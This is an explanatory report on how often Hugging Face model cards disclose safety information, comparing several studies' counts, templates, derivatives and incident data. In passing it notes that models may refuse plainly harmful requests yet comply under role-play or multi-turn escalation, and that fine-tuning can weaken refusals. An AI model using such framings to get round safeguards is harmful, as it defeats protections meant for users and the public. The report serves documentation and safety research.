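# What community model cards disclose about safety, and what disclosure rules would change

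## What a community model card is and what it could say about safety

A model card is the page of documentation that accompanies an AI model on a site where people share models. The largest such site is Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish a model. The card is the main place, and often the only one, where the publisher explains what the model does, how they trained it and where it fails. A community model is one that an individual, group or company has uploaded to such a public site without prior review. Whoever downloads it receives files of numerical weights, and reading them will not reveal whether the model gives wrong answers about medication or helps with a request that an earlier version refused. The user has to test the model or rely on what the publisher wrote.

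### How models get onto Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Sharing*, a guide for users of its Transformers software library, describes two ways to upload a model. A programmer creates an account and an access token, logs in, and calls the function push_to_hub, which creates a repository (the model's folder on the site) and sends the files. Someone who would rather not write code can fill in a web form, choosing an owner, a name, a licence and whether the model is public, and then drag the files into the browser. Hugging Face lists no review step for either method. It "highly recommends" a card, but its course for newcomers, *Building a model card*, states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

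The site has grown fast. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 model repositories from 20,455 accounts in October 2022, in *What's documented in AI?*. By August 2026 there were 2.96 million public repositories, up from 2.43 million in January, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). Industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while the share for developers with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%, according to Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). Many of these developers adapt, compress and redistribute models that larger organisations trained.

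Use is far more concentrated than publishing. About half of all models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of downloads. A disclosure rule for every upload would therefore apply mostly to models that hardly anyone uses, while a rule for the top 200 would cover about half of all downloads and leave out more than two million models.

### Base models and derivatives

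Very many uploads are derivatives, meaning models that someone made from an existing one, the base model. Hugging Face distinguishes four relations between the two:

- A fine-tuned model results from further training of the base model on new data, usually a small amount, which changes the model's weights.
- An adapter is a small extra set of weights. Its maker trains only these and leaves the base model as it was; the user loads both together.
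- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- A quantized model is a compressed copy. It stores the same weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. One tree, which starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and only two of the fine-tuned ones have descendants. Other families are much larger. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source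 of derivatives in the same ranking is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models. The immediate parent of a fine-tuned model may therefore be a third party's copy of the original release.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz et al., 2025) found that people who adapt generative models mostly train adapters, while people who adapt classifiers almost always retrain all the weights. About half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used adapters, compared with the great majority for the newer Flux and Llama 3.

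In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) attributed 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models whose makers had continued the original broad training, and 4% to quantized models. Models at least two steps removed from their origin accounted for 7%. A user of one of those would have to read at least three cards to learn its whole history, and could do so only if every uploader had named the parent model.

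### From the original proposal to an optional template

The model card was first proposed for a different setting, at a time when researchers kept finding systematic errors in commercial systems after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that face recognition products failed to detect her face, and she and collaborators went on to show that such products made more errors on darker-skinned women. Documentation, where it existed, gave buyers almost no way to foresee such errors. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model, so that people could see what it was for and avoid using it for unsuitable purposes. They intended it for policymakers, developers choosing between models, and people affected by a model's decisions.

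Their card has nine parts. Model details include the model's maker, date, version, type and licence, and an address for questions. Intended use covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope. Factors are the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary, such as skin type, camera and lighting. The metrics part explains which measures the developer chose and why. Two parts describe the evaluation data and the training data. Quantitative analyses give the results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older men. Ethical considerations include sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them and how likely they are. The last part contains remaining caveats and recommendations.

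The paper shows the intended level of detail with an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out using the program to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only appearance. It also gives error rates by age and gender, which show that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling more often than it does other groups.

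Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creator, and they doubted that any standard format would soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing in addition to cards. They also assumed that a card would accompany a model only after careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. On an open sharing site, nobody carries out that review unless the uploader does. Their list of prompts also has no line for a base model, and it is better suited to a team that has trained and tested its own classifier than to a person who modifies someone else's chatbot.

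Hugging Face, which Mitchell joined, filled part of that gap. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) introduced an updated template, an annotated version with instructions, and a tool for writing cards without programming. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card on the site is a text file named README.md that starts with machine-readable fields for the licence, language, datasets, base model and so on, followed by ordinary text. The site uses these fields to display the licence, link to the base model and let users filter models. For a merge, the uploader lists several base models. If the card has the tag "not-for-all-audiences", visitors must click through a notice before they see the page.

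Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for much more in the text. Under the template, a full card needs a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who can analyse how technology and society interact. One person may fill all three roles, as a lone uploader must. The societal impact assessment, the section most directly about safety testing, is optional. It prompts the writer to report, for example, whether anyone has tested the model for violent content or for sexual imagery of people who did not consent.

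The software can also generate a card automatically at upload. If the uploader never edits it, the card keeps its placeholder text. One text classifier on the site still has the default page, *Model Card for Model ID*, with "More Information Needed" in place of the developer, licence, base model, training data and risks. Another uploader's model, with the same default card, was downloaded 41 times in a month. Laufer and colleagues found wording typical of automatic generation on about 30% of derivatives, though some of those cards may also include useful details that the software filled in.

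The only finished sentence about safety in the classifier's blank card is the template's statement that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". Any count of cards based on a search for the word "risk" will include this one.

### Safety-relevant facts

A fact about a model is safety-relevant if it would help a user foresee or prevent harm. Seven kinds of safety-relevant facts matter most for community models, and Hugging Face's template has an obvious place for only some of them.

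| Safety-relevant fact | Place in Hugging Face's template |
|---|---|
| The base model, and what the uploader changed | Base-model field; optional line in the text; training sections |
| Whether anyone tested safety after the change, how, and with what score | Optional societal impact assessment |
| Known failures | Section on bias, risks and limitations |
| Safeguards that the change weakened or removed | No place of its own |
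| Data sources, including text that other models generated | Dataset field and training-data section; no separate line for generated text |
| Intended and excluded uses | Sections on direct, downstream and out-of-scope use |
| A contact for reports of problems | Contact section, meant for questions about the card |

The name of the base model is useful because it lets the user look up what others have already found out about that model. But the base model's test scores describe it before the change, so the list also includes testing done afterward. Each score also needs a description of the test method. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that a model may refuse a harmful request made plainly but comply when the user sets up a role-play or escalates over several turns.

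The list includes generated text for a related reason. Developers often train a model on another model's output, or on its judgements of which answer is better. Chae and colleagues argue that unless developers disclose this, users cannot tell whether the model's way of refusing requests comes from the other model, or what problems came with the data.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) lists 43 ethical requirements drawn from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. They include audit procedures and the privacy of people in the training data. The seven kinds of fact are a much shorter and narrower list, and most are things a single uploader already knows or could find out with a modest test.

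### Boilerplate

A card can have boilerplate in every section, text so general that it would be equally true of most other models, and still contain none of these facts. For a programming model that might help someone write malicious software, a boilerplate sentence would be "This model may generate harmful content." A specific sentence, with invented figures, would be "Of 200 requests for malicious code, this model fulfilled 58; its base model fulfilled 9."

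One way to tell a generic safety sentence from a specific one is to imagine it on an unrelated model's card, where a generic sentence would still be true and a specific one would almost certainly be false. A sentence that fits both models doesn't help a user compare them. Chae and colleagues use nearly the same generic phrase as their example of a disclaimer that gives no test method, observed failure or conditions under which safety gets worse.

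Real cards also contain a lot of text between these extremes. Liang and colleagues quote a developer who warned that a model built on BERT, an older language model from Google, "may have the same biases" as BERT. Readers can learn from this where to look for biases, but nobody had checked whether the model had them. By contrast, users can act on another limitation found on cards, a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

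*RiskRAG* (Rao, 2025) reports that among the few model cards that mention risks, 96% copy content from a small set of other cards. Some of that copying may be harmless, because a precise warning about a base model probably still applies to a compressed version of it, but the same warning may be out of date after fine-tuning.

### Four questions about any fact on a card

As an ordinary example, suppose someone fine-tunes an open chat model with 8 billion parameters (its numerical weights) on 100 million tokens of programming text so that it writes better code, then uploads the result to Hugging Face. They know which base model they used and where the text came from, but they have not checked whether the new model still refuses the requests the base model refused.

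Debates about model cards often conflate four questions: whether anyone knows a fact, whether the publisher writes it down, whether users read it, and whether it changes a decision. The answers differ for the programming model.

Nobody knows how the model's refusals have changed, so no template can get uploaders to report it until somebody runs a test. If a rule only required uploaders to publish the safety results they have, an uploader with no results could leave this section of the card empty and still fully comply.

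The base model is different because the uploader knows it but may not bother to enter it. Better forms and automatic filling can help, because the model's name is often already in the training software's settings. They help less with text that takes judgement. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write.

It is harder to tell whether people read model cards than whether they write them. Download counts don't measure readership, because a programmer can load a model with a line of code without opening its page, and Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. People inside companies may also look elsewhere, since Hugging Face's *User Studies* mentions business analysts who rely on Confluence, a company wiki, for information about models.

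Even when people read a disclosure, it may not change their choice. Suppose the uploader tested the model and wrote on the card that it now fulfils many requests for malicious code. A hobbyist who wants help with a private project could reasonably download it anyway. A company planning to use it in a public product has good reason to look for another model or add a filter. Someone who wants malicious code could use the same information to choose this model.

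## Counts of what the cards contain

Large counts measure only whether publishers write a fact on a card, which is one of the four questions about that fact. Several research teams have run such counts on Hugging Face since 2022. Their figures for safety information range from under 1% to 75%, mostly because the teams counted different things. The most useful single figure is that about 2% of cards had any substantive text about risks in July 2024.

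### How many models have a card

| Date | Models | Models with a card | Share | Models without a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 32,111 | 42.8% | 42,859 |
| July 2024 | 765,973 | 461,181 | 60.2% | 304,792 |
| September 2026 | 3,030,698 | 2,012,244 | 66.4% | 1,018,454 |

The 2022 figures come from Liang and colleagues. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a new count from July 2024. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports another from September 2026, made during a search of the site for references to the EU's AI Act. The text of the 2022 study gives the share as 44.2%, but 32,111 is 42.8% of 74,970, and one of the study's captions also gives 42.8%.

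The 2026 count is a lower bound, because publishers deleted some repositories or restricted access to them before the researchers could fetch the cards. It counts any README file as a card, even an empty one. In 2025 Laufer and colleagues found cards on 67.0% of 1.86 million models, so the share seems to have stopped rising. Because the site keeps growing, the number of models without a card has risen from about 43,000 to more than a million.

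Most of those models get little use. Models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022. In January 2026 Chae and colleagues found a card on 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models (large general models whose weights anyone can download). For popular models, the open question is therefore what the card contains. Cards are often too short for much detail. Laufer and colleagues put the median card at 238 words, although the longest has 2.8 million.

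### The 2022 count

Liang and colleagues collected every card on the site as of 1 October 2022. They removed tables, code, links and images, then sorted the remaining sections by keywords in both the headings and the text, because publishers put the same information under different headings. A section that mentioned CO2, for example, counted as environmental impact.

Text about training appeared in 74.3% of cards, but only 17.4% had anything on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Newer models were less likely to have a limitations section. After adjustment for model type, the share with one fell by almost 0.3 percentage points a week.

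About 30% of limitations sections discussed problems with the data, and 27% discussed problems with the model. Among sections on uses, 8.1% named a use to avoid. Evaluation sections tended to report one score for a whole test set rather than the results by group that the original model card proposal called for.

Of the 32,111 cards, 639 had an environmental section, and 542 of those had wording that came from Hugging Face's automatic training tools, which measure a model's carbon emissions and write the result into the card. Without those tools, about 100 cards would have had an environmental section. The software would have to run a test before it could fill in safety results the same way.

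### Placeholder text and duplicates

Rao and colleagues searched the 461,181 cards of July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. They found at least one such section on 64,116 cards, or 13.9%.

Most of these sections contained no real information about risks. On 52,983 cards, the publisher had left the template's request for that information in place. Another 1,465 cards had nothing substantive, and some of these only referred the reader to a different card. That leaves 9,668 cards with substantive content about risks, or 2.1% of all cards.

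The researchers then treated sections with identical text as copies and kept only the most downloaded card from each set, which left 2,672 cards. The finding that 96% of risk sections are copies comes from this step. Of the roughly 61,400 duplicates, 52,983 were untouched template text, so the 96% mostly reflects unedited templates rather than publishers copying each other's warnings. Among the 9,668 cards with real content, about 7,000 (72%) repeated text from another card.

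Matching identical text misses near-copies, so a section that differs from another by one word still counts as unique. The team therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extract each risk as a short phrase. Its output agreed with human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The team then merged phrases that were close in both wording and meaning and reviewed the rest by hand, which reduced 3,588 phrases to 2,863 distinct risks.

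Even in this cleaned list, some entries would fit almost any model, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Others would help a user, such as warnings that an image model does badly on JPEG artifacts or that a classifier struggles with the emotion "fear". About 44% of the risks concerned discrimination or toxic content, 37% technical failures and limitations, and 4% malicious use. Malicious use made up a much larger share of the incident reports that the team compared with the list.

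Rao and colleagues also applied their method to Liang and colleagues' collection, to see how reporting had changed in two years.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 5,546 (17.3%) or 4,546 (14.2%) | 64,116 (13.9%) |
| Cards with substantive risk text | 4,179 (13.0%) | 9,668 (2.1%) |
| Cards with unique risk text | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

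The paper gives two totals for 2022 risk sections. Its methods and table of statistics give 5,546, which is close to the number of limitations sections that Liang and colleagues found in the same cards. Its results give 4,546, the sum of the 4,179 cards with risk information and the 367 without. One total is presumably a typo. The paper reports that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%, but if the smaller total is correct, the share barely fell.

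The share of cards with substantive risk text (third row) changed much more, dropping from 13.0% to 2.1%. (If 5,546 is the correct total, the 2022 share could have been as high as 16%.) The number of such cards more than doubled over the period, but the total number of cards grew 14-fold.

The share of risk sections with no content rose from about 8% in 2022 to 85% in 2024. Hugging Face's template is a more likely cause than copying from original models. By 2024, the company's software was producing cards with a risk heading and nothing underneath, so a count of headings would have missed most of the decline in substantive text. Rao and colleagues suspect that publishers of derivatives reuse the risk sections of the original models, which could explain why unique text became rarer. It would not explain why substantive text did, because anyone who copies a card with a real warning copies the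 warning too.

Copying became less common among the cards with real content. About 92% of them repeated another card's text in 2022, compared with 72% in 2024. However, the unique sections also became shorter, falling from an average of 883 characters to 760.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies focus on models that people use. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from 2.94 million models and kept the 97,940 (about 3%) with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model's parts, sources, licence and documentation. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The tool reads a model's page and files and fills in a fixed list of fields.

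The tool found a licence for 73.14% of the models and a training dataset for 39.35%. It filled in the technical limitations field for 16.74% and the safety risks field for 9.76%. Almost every inventory (99.99%) had a model description, but the description was meaningful in only 211 (0.22%) and filler in the rest. A rule that checks only whether the description field contains text would pass nearly all the inventories.

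The study recorded zero for several fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics. These zeros cannot be accurate descriptions of the cards, because other researchers have found many cards with sections on intended use, and it is hardly possible that none of 97,940 downloaded models had one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limitations in the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The same limitations could make the 9.76% for safety risks too low and may account for some of the meaningless descriptions. The study is better evidence of what software can currently extract from cards than of what a person would find in them.

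Its comparisons between groups of models are more reliable because the tool treated every model the same way. Among models with a licence, a named dataset and a link to a research paper, 37% had something on limitations and 29% on safety risks, compared with 2.9% and 1.3% of models with none of the three. Publishers who document one thing tend to document others, so a missing licence suggests that safety information is probably missing too.

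Chae and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for safety keywords. They found at least one on 376 cards, or 75.2%. This is the highest figure in the literature on Hugging Face cards, largely because some of the keywords are very general. They based the keywords on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. The word "capabilities" counts as a sign of two topics, information security and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would register under both. Those were the two most frequent categories, with 288 and 256 models. Instructions to set up a Python "environment" would count as a statement on environmental impact.

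The list also contains "harm", "bias", "privacy" and "illegal", and a card could hardly discuss safety without using any of the listed words. So 124 of the 500 most popular models had no card or a card with practically nothing on safety. For the other 376, the search cannot show whether the card reports a test result or only mentions a listed word in passing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on restoring safeguards to fine-tuned models, uses keywords more carefully. It describes a keyword search for terms such as "safety" and "refusal" as a first filter, followed by a manual shortlist, to find models with particular kinds of documentation.

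Chae and colleagues also looked for acceptable use policies, which list forbidden or restricted uses. Only 106 of the 500 models (21.2%) had one. They did not count Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba publishes its policy on a website and does not mention it in the cards or licences. Counting them would almost double the share. The exclusion makes sense for measuring what a user can learn from the card, but it does not follow that four in five developers have no policy.

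A third group, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), judged the content of 100 cards directly in *AI Transparency Atlas*, marking each of 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often only superficially. The researchers write that safety-critical topics often fall below 50%, but the only percentage they report below that level is for interpretability (whether anyone can explain the model's outputs), at about 20%.

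The sample was probably much better documented than the site as a whole. More than 90% of these 100 cards covered evaluation metrics, whereas Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections on 15.4% of all cards and on 47% of the top 100. Mamirov and colleagues describe their cards as spanning diverse model types, sizes and uses, which suggests that they chose cards for variety rather than at random.

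The cards also had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation. An automatic search for a few standard headings will therefore miss sections, and a search for individual words will pick up unrelated text.

### Why estimates run from under 1% to 75%

The table lists the main estimates from lowest to highest. A writer could cite any of them as the share of models or cards that "disclose safety information".

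| Estimate | Study and date of data | Denominator | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Rao and colleagues, July 2024 | All 765,973 models | Unique risk text |
| 0.6% | Same | All 461,181 cards | Unique risk text |
| 2.1% | Same | All 461,181 cards | Substantive risk text, including copies |
| 9.8% | Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Safety-risk field filled in by a tool |
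| 13.9% | Rao and colleagues, July 2024 | All 461,181 cards | Any risk section, including placeholders |
| 17.4% | Liang and colleagues, October 2022 | All 32,111 cards | Limitations section, found by keyword |
| 39.0% | Same | 100 most downloaded models with cards | Limitations section, found by keyword |
| About 65% | Mamirov and colleagues, 2025 | 100 selected cards | Safety evaluation mentioned at all |
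| 75.2% | Chae and colleagues, January 2026 | 500 most downloaded models | At least one safety keyword |

In two of the studies' collections, the choice of what to count affects the estimate far more than the choice of models. For the same set of cards in Rao and colleagues' study, tightening the rule from any risk section to unique risk text lowers the estimate from 13.9% to 0.6%, a factor of 24. In Liang and colleagues' data, applying the same rule to only the top 100 cards instead of all cards raises the estimate from 17.4% to 39.0%, a factor of a little over two.

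Weighting by downloads again changes the results, this time for training data disclosure. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Pepe and colleagues in which 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The download-weighted share is closer to what a typical user encounters, because a simple count of models gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users.

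The best available estimate of the share of cards across the whole site that contain any real information about risk is 2.1%. It excludes blank templates but counts useful warnings that appear on several cards. The estimate is over two years old and includes remarks as vague as "makes mistakes", so the share of cards with a specific, checkable fact about safety must be lower. None of these studies gives an equivalent figure for the most downloaded models. That share is probably well above 2.1% and below 75.2%, a range too wide to help much in drafting a rule for popular models.

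### Whether popular models have better cards

Two of the studies appear to contradict each other. Liang and colleagues found that, among models with cards, the 100 most downloaded had much longer and fuller cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation.

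Part of the answer is that the studies compared different models. Liang and colleagues compared the most popular models with the many uploads that hardly anyone used. Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500, where even the lowest-ranked model is popular. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, a study of Hugging Face's dataset cards, also compared the extremes and found an even larger gap. Publishers had completed every suggested section for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

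This cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2022 there was a gap within the top 500 as well. The averages that Liang and colleagues report imply about 387 words per card for models ranked 101 to 500, well below the 521 words for the top 100. But a longer card does not necessarily disclose more about safety. Disclaimers appeared in 89% of the limitations sections in the top 100, compared with 12% across all cards. Some of the additional text on popular cards told users that the model was only for demonstration, or that they were responsible for the risks of deploying it, which may have done more to protect the publisher than to inform the user.

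Keyword counts are also a rough measure of depth. When many of the hits are words like "capabilities", the counts could hide a real link between popularity and safety information. The most popular models have also changed since 2022, when many came from academic research and two-thirds of the top 100 cards had a citation section. By 2026 a few large developers supplied much of the top 500. Cards from Meta and Google had many safety keywords and those for Qwen had few, regardless of how popular each model was.

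Both findings can therefore be true. Popularity distinguishes models with some documentation from those with little or none, but among today's most popular models, the developer better predicts how much safety text a card has. The cards with unique risk text in Rao and colleagues' data averaged 118,508 downloads, but this does not help settle the matter because the team kept the most downloaded card from each set of duplicates, which raises the average.

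Nearly all of the 200 most downloaded models have a card, so requiring one would change almost nothing for this group. Rules about what a card must contain would affect some developers much more than others.

### When copied text is legitimate

An accurate card for a close copy of another model should resemble the original's card, so whether copied text is legitimate depends on what the uploader changed. A study that discards duplicates misses this distinction because it treats all copying as a loss of information.

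- Someone who converts a model to another file format without altering the weights can copy the whole card, as long as it names the original.
- A compressed copy has the same training data and intended uses as its source, so text about these remains accurate. Test scores may shift slightly, and the card should make clear that they belong to the uncompressed model.
- After further training, a warning about biased text in the original data still applies, but claims about refusals, error rates or safety tests may not.
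- In a merge, the card of one parent covers only part of the model. The uploader would need to draw on the cards of all the parents, and the combination may behave unlike any of them.

Developers who release one model in several sizes have good reason to reuse text about data and purpose across the cards, but a failure rate measured on the largest version is weak evidence of how often the smallest fails.

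Neither of Rao and colleagues' stricter figures captures these differences. If 50 people publish compressed copies of a model and all paste in its precise warning, the count of unique text includes only one card. If they instead link to the original card, which keeps the warning up to date, Rao and colleagues class their sections as lacking substantive information. To find out how much copying is harmless, researchers would have to locate each duplicate card's model in its family and then check which statements still held. Laufer and colleagues' family trees would make the first step possible wherever uploaders named the base model.

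Uploaders can also copy too little. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to get shorter from one generation of models to the next, and to rely more on templates and automatic text. A model two generations after the original may therefore have a blank risk section, even if the original's card gave a precise warning. However, many of the 269 models with the highest completeness scores in Erfan and colleagues' study were compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, perhaps because their makers had copied the original documentation.

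An uploader who fine-tuned a chat model to write better code could reasonably copy the base model's list of supported languages and the description of its original training data. If the base card reports that the model refused 95% of requests for malicious code, the uploader would need to say that this result is for the base model, or test the fine-tuned model.

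## Cards compared with incidents and safety tests

Counting sections and keywords cannot show whether publishers write about the risks that matter, so researchers have compared cards with news reports of harm, published ethics guidelines and the models' measured behaviour. The most serious gap is in the cards for derivatives. Few publishers of fine-tuned models write anything about safety. In a small set of derivatives where researchers both read the cards and tested the models, the presence of a safety note did not predict how safely the model behaved.

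### Risks in cards and harms in the news

Rao and colleagues compared the risks in their July 2024 cards with two public collections. The AI Incident Database records cases in which an AI system failed or caused harm. Contributors submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group reports of the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, based on 4,406 reports. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, so it reflects what researchers worry about.

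| Type of risk | Share of risks in cards | Share of risks in research | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

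In the research column, the top two rows together make up the remaining 40% or so.

Malicious use is common in the incidents but rarely mentioned in the cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents. In one example, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence account for another 7%. The closest thing to a fraud warning that the researchers quote is "outputs realistic faces", from the card for a text-to-video model. They consider it too vague to help anyone prevent harm.

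GPT-4o did most of the sorting. It classified each card risk and each incident three times, and the researchers kept any category that came up at least twice. The resulting categories matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 card risks. On the MIT list, which had already been labelled by hand, the model was right 83% of the time, and many of its errors involved risks that fit two categories. Errors on that scale could explain the small gap on misinformation (10% against 13%), but are unlikely to explain the gap on malicious use.

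The percentages for cards are shares of all risk mentions, not shares of cards. The 9,668 cards with substantive risk text contained 37,401 mentions, or about four each. If 4% of mentions concern malicious use, that is roughly 1,500, so at most about 15% of these cards, or 0.3% of all cards on the site, raise the subject. Mentions include duplicates, so a warning that a thousand uploaders copied counts a thousand times. The duplicates probably matter little here, because the shares for discrimination and system failures are the same in the researchers' list of unique risks.

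The incident figures also have problems, because news outlets cover events that are sudden, visible and easy to explain, such as deepfake scams. Slow harms such as worse working conditions rarely produce a news story, which may be why they make up 18% of the risks in research but only 4% of incidents. A fine-tuned model that gives a company's staff wrong answers for months may never reach the database.

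The incidents also involve all kinds of AI. In one, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Another concerns the results of a Google image search. Neither is much help in deciding what a community model's card should include. Also, not every card should devote a fifth of its risk section to misuse, since a model that sorts product reviews is of little use to a fraudster. A fairer test would compare the cards of image, voice and video generators with incidents involving those kinds of model.

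The gap makes sense given what publishers can observe. They see their model's errors in testing and write about them, sometimes in useful detail ("texts longer than 128 tokens"), but they don't see what strangers do with the model after downloading it. A publisher can't predict a particular scam, but does know, or can easily check, whether the model imitates real people's faces or voices and whether anyone can detect its output. The publisher of Bark, a speech generator, released a tool for detecting audio made with it and mentioned the tool on the card.

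Publishers have begun to pay more attention to misuse. It made up about 1% of the risks in cards in 2022, and its share had grown fourfold by 2024. The share for privacy and security grew sixfold over the same period.

### What close readings found

An earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024), looked at how useful such warnings are. It started from the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023 and several hundred projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The researchers used keywords to find documents that discussed ethics, kept one from each group of near-identical texts, and read the remaining 265, of which 186 came from Hugging Face. Their percentages therefore describe only documents that already discussed ethics, and they predate most models in use today.

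Many of the warnings were boilerplate. About 38% of the mentions of biased output named no particular bias, and 29% of the mentions of offensive content gave only a general caution. Of the recommendations, 30% told developers to assess the risks themselves, 15% told them to fine-tune the model further, and 33% were even vaguer, such as advice to take "appropriate" measures. Only 22% suggested a specific measure, such as filtering the model's input or output.

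Some cards are far better because they give users results they can check. The card for ALBERT, an older language model, includes code that shows how its predictions differ for men and women. Another, for a model that detects toxic comments, has a table of results by ethnic group, gender and disability.

About 20% of the Hugging Face cards mentioned misuse, close to the ceiling of 15% implied by Rao and colleagues' figures. Most of these mentions concerned harmful or offensive content (63%), followed by disinformation (18%) and privacy violations (11%). Gao and colleagues don't report a category for fraud, the most common malicious use in the incident data.

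The cards discussed safety testing less often than misuse. Only 4.8% of the Hugging Face cards addressed efforts to reduce risk after the model was built, and some of these only acknowledged that the publisher had made none.

Puhlfürß and colleagues checked ten cards against their list of 43 ethical requirements. They drew five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The praised cards covered 13 requirements between them and the trending cards 11. Together, the ten cards covered 15 and left 28 unaddressed.

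Some of those 28 are a lot to ask of a model card, such as an explanation of how people in the training data can withdraw their consent. Others relate more directly to safety. One of the ten cards reported an audit, one described measures to make the model safer, and one gave a direct contact for the developers. None explained where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed the training data. Four of the five praised cards recommended ways to reduce risk, but none of the trending ones did. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage. Half of them were chosen for their quality, so an ordinary card probably covers less.

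Information missing from a card may still be public. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) scored 26 code-writing models on how much their publishers disclose about the models' origins, including consent, licensing, wages and energy use. The average was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only the cards and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references to papers and other documents. None of the 26 cards included the machine-readable field for carbon emissions, but the paper on one of the models, OLMo 2, reports emissions of about 52 tonnes from training the 7-billion-parameter version.

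The choice of documents also changed the apparent trend. Where disclosure changed substantially between releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the fuller set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Xu and colleagues also found references that led to documents about a different version of the model. Most of the ten publishers they studied are organisations that write technical papers. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model usually has no paper of its own, so any references on its card tend to lead to documents about the base model.

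For one type of harm, sexual abuse images of children, the law limits what any publisher can find out. Deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or do not test at all (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*). A publisher can still report whether it screened the training data, but this does not establish what the model can generate. In an experiment with a harmless stand-in, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and of people with glasses, but none of blond people with glasses. The models could still generate blond people with glasses. The best-documented examples in this area come mostly from companies, which can work with child-safety organisations in ways that a lone uploader cannot.

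### Whether safety changed after fine-tuning

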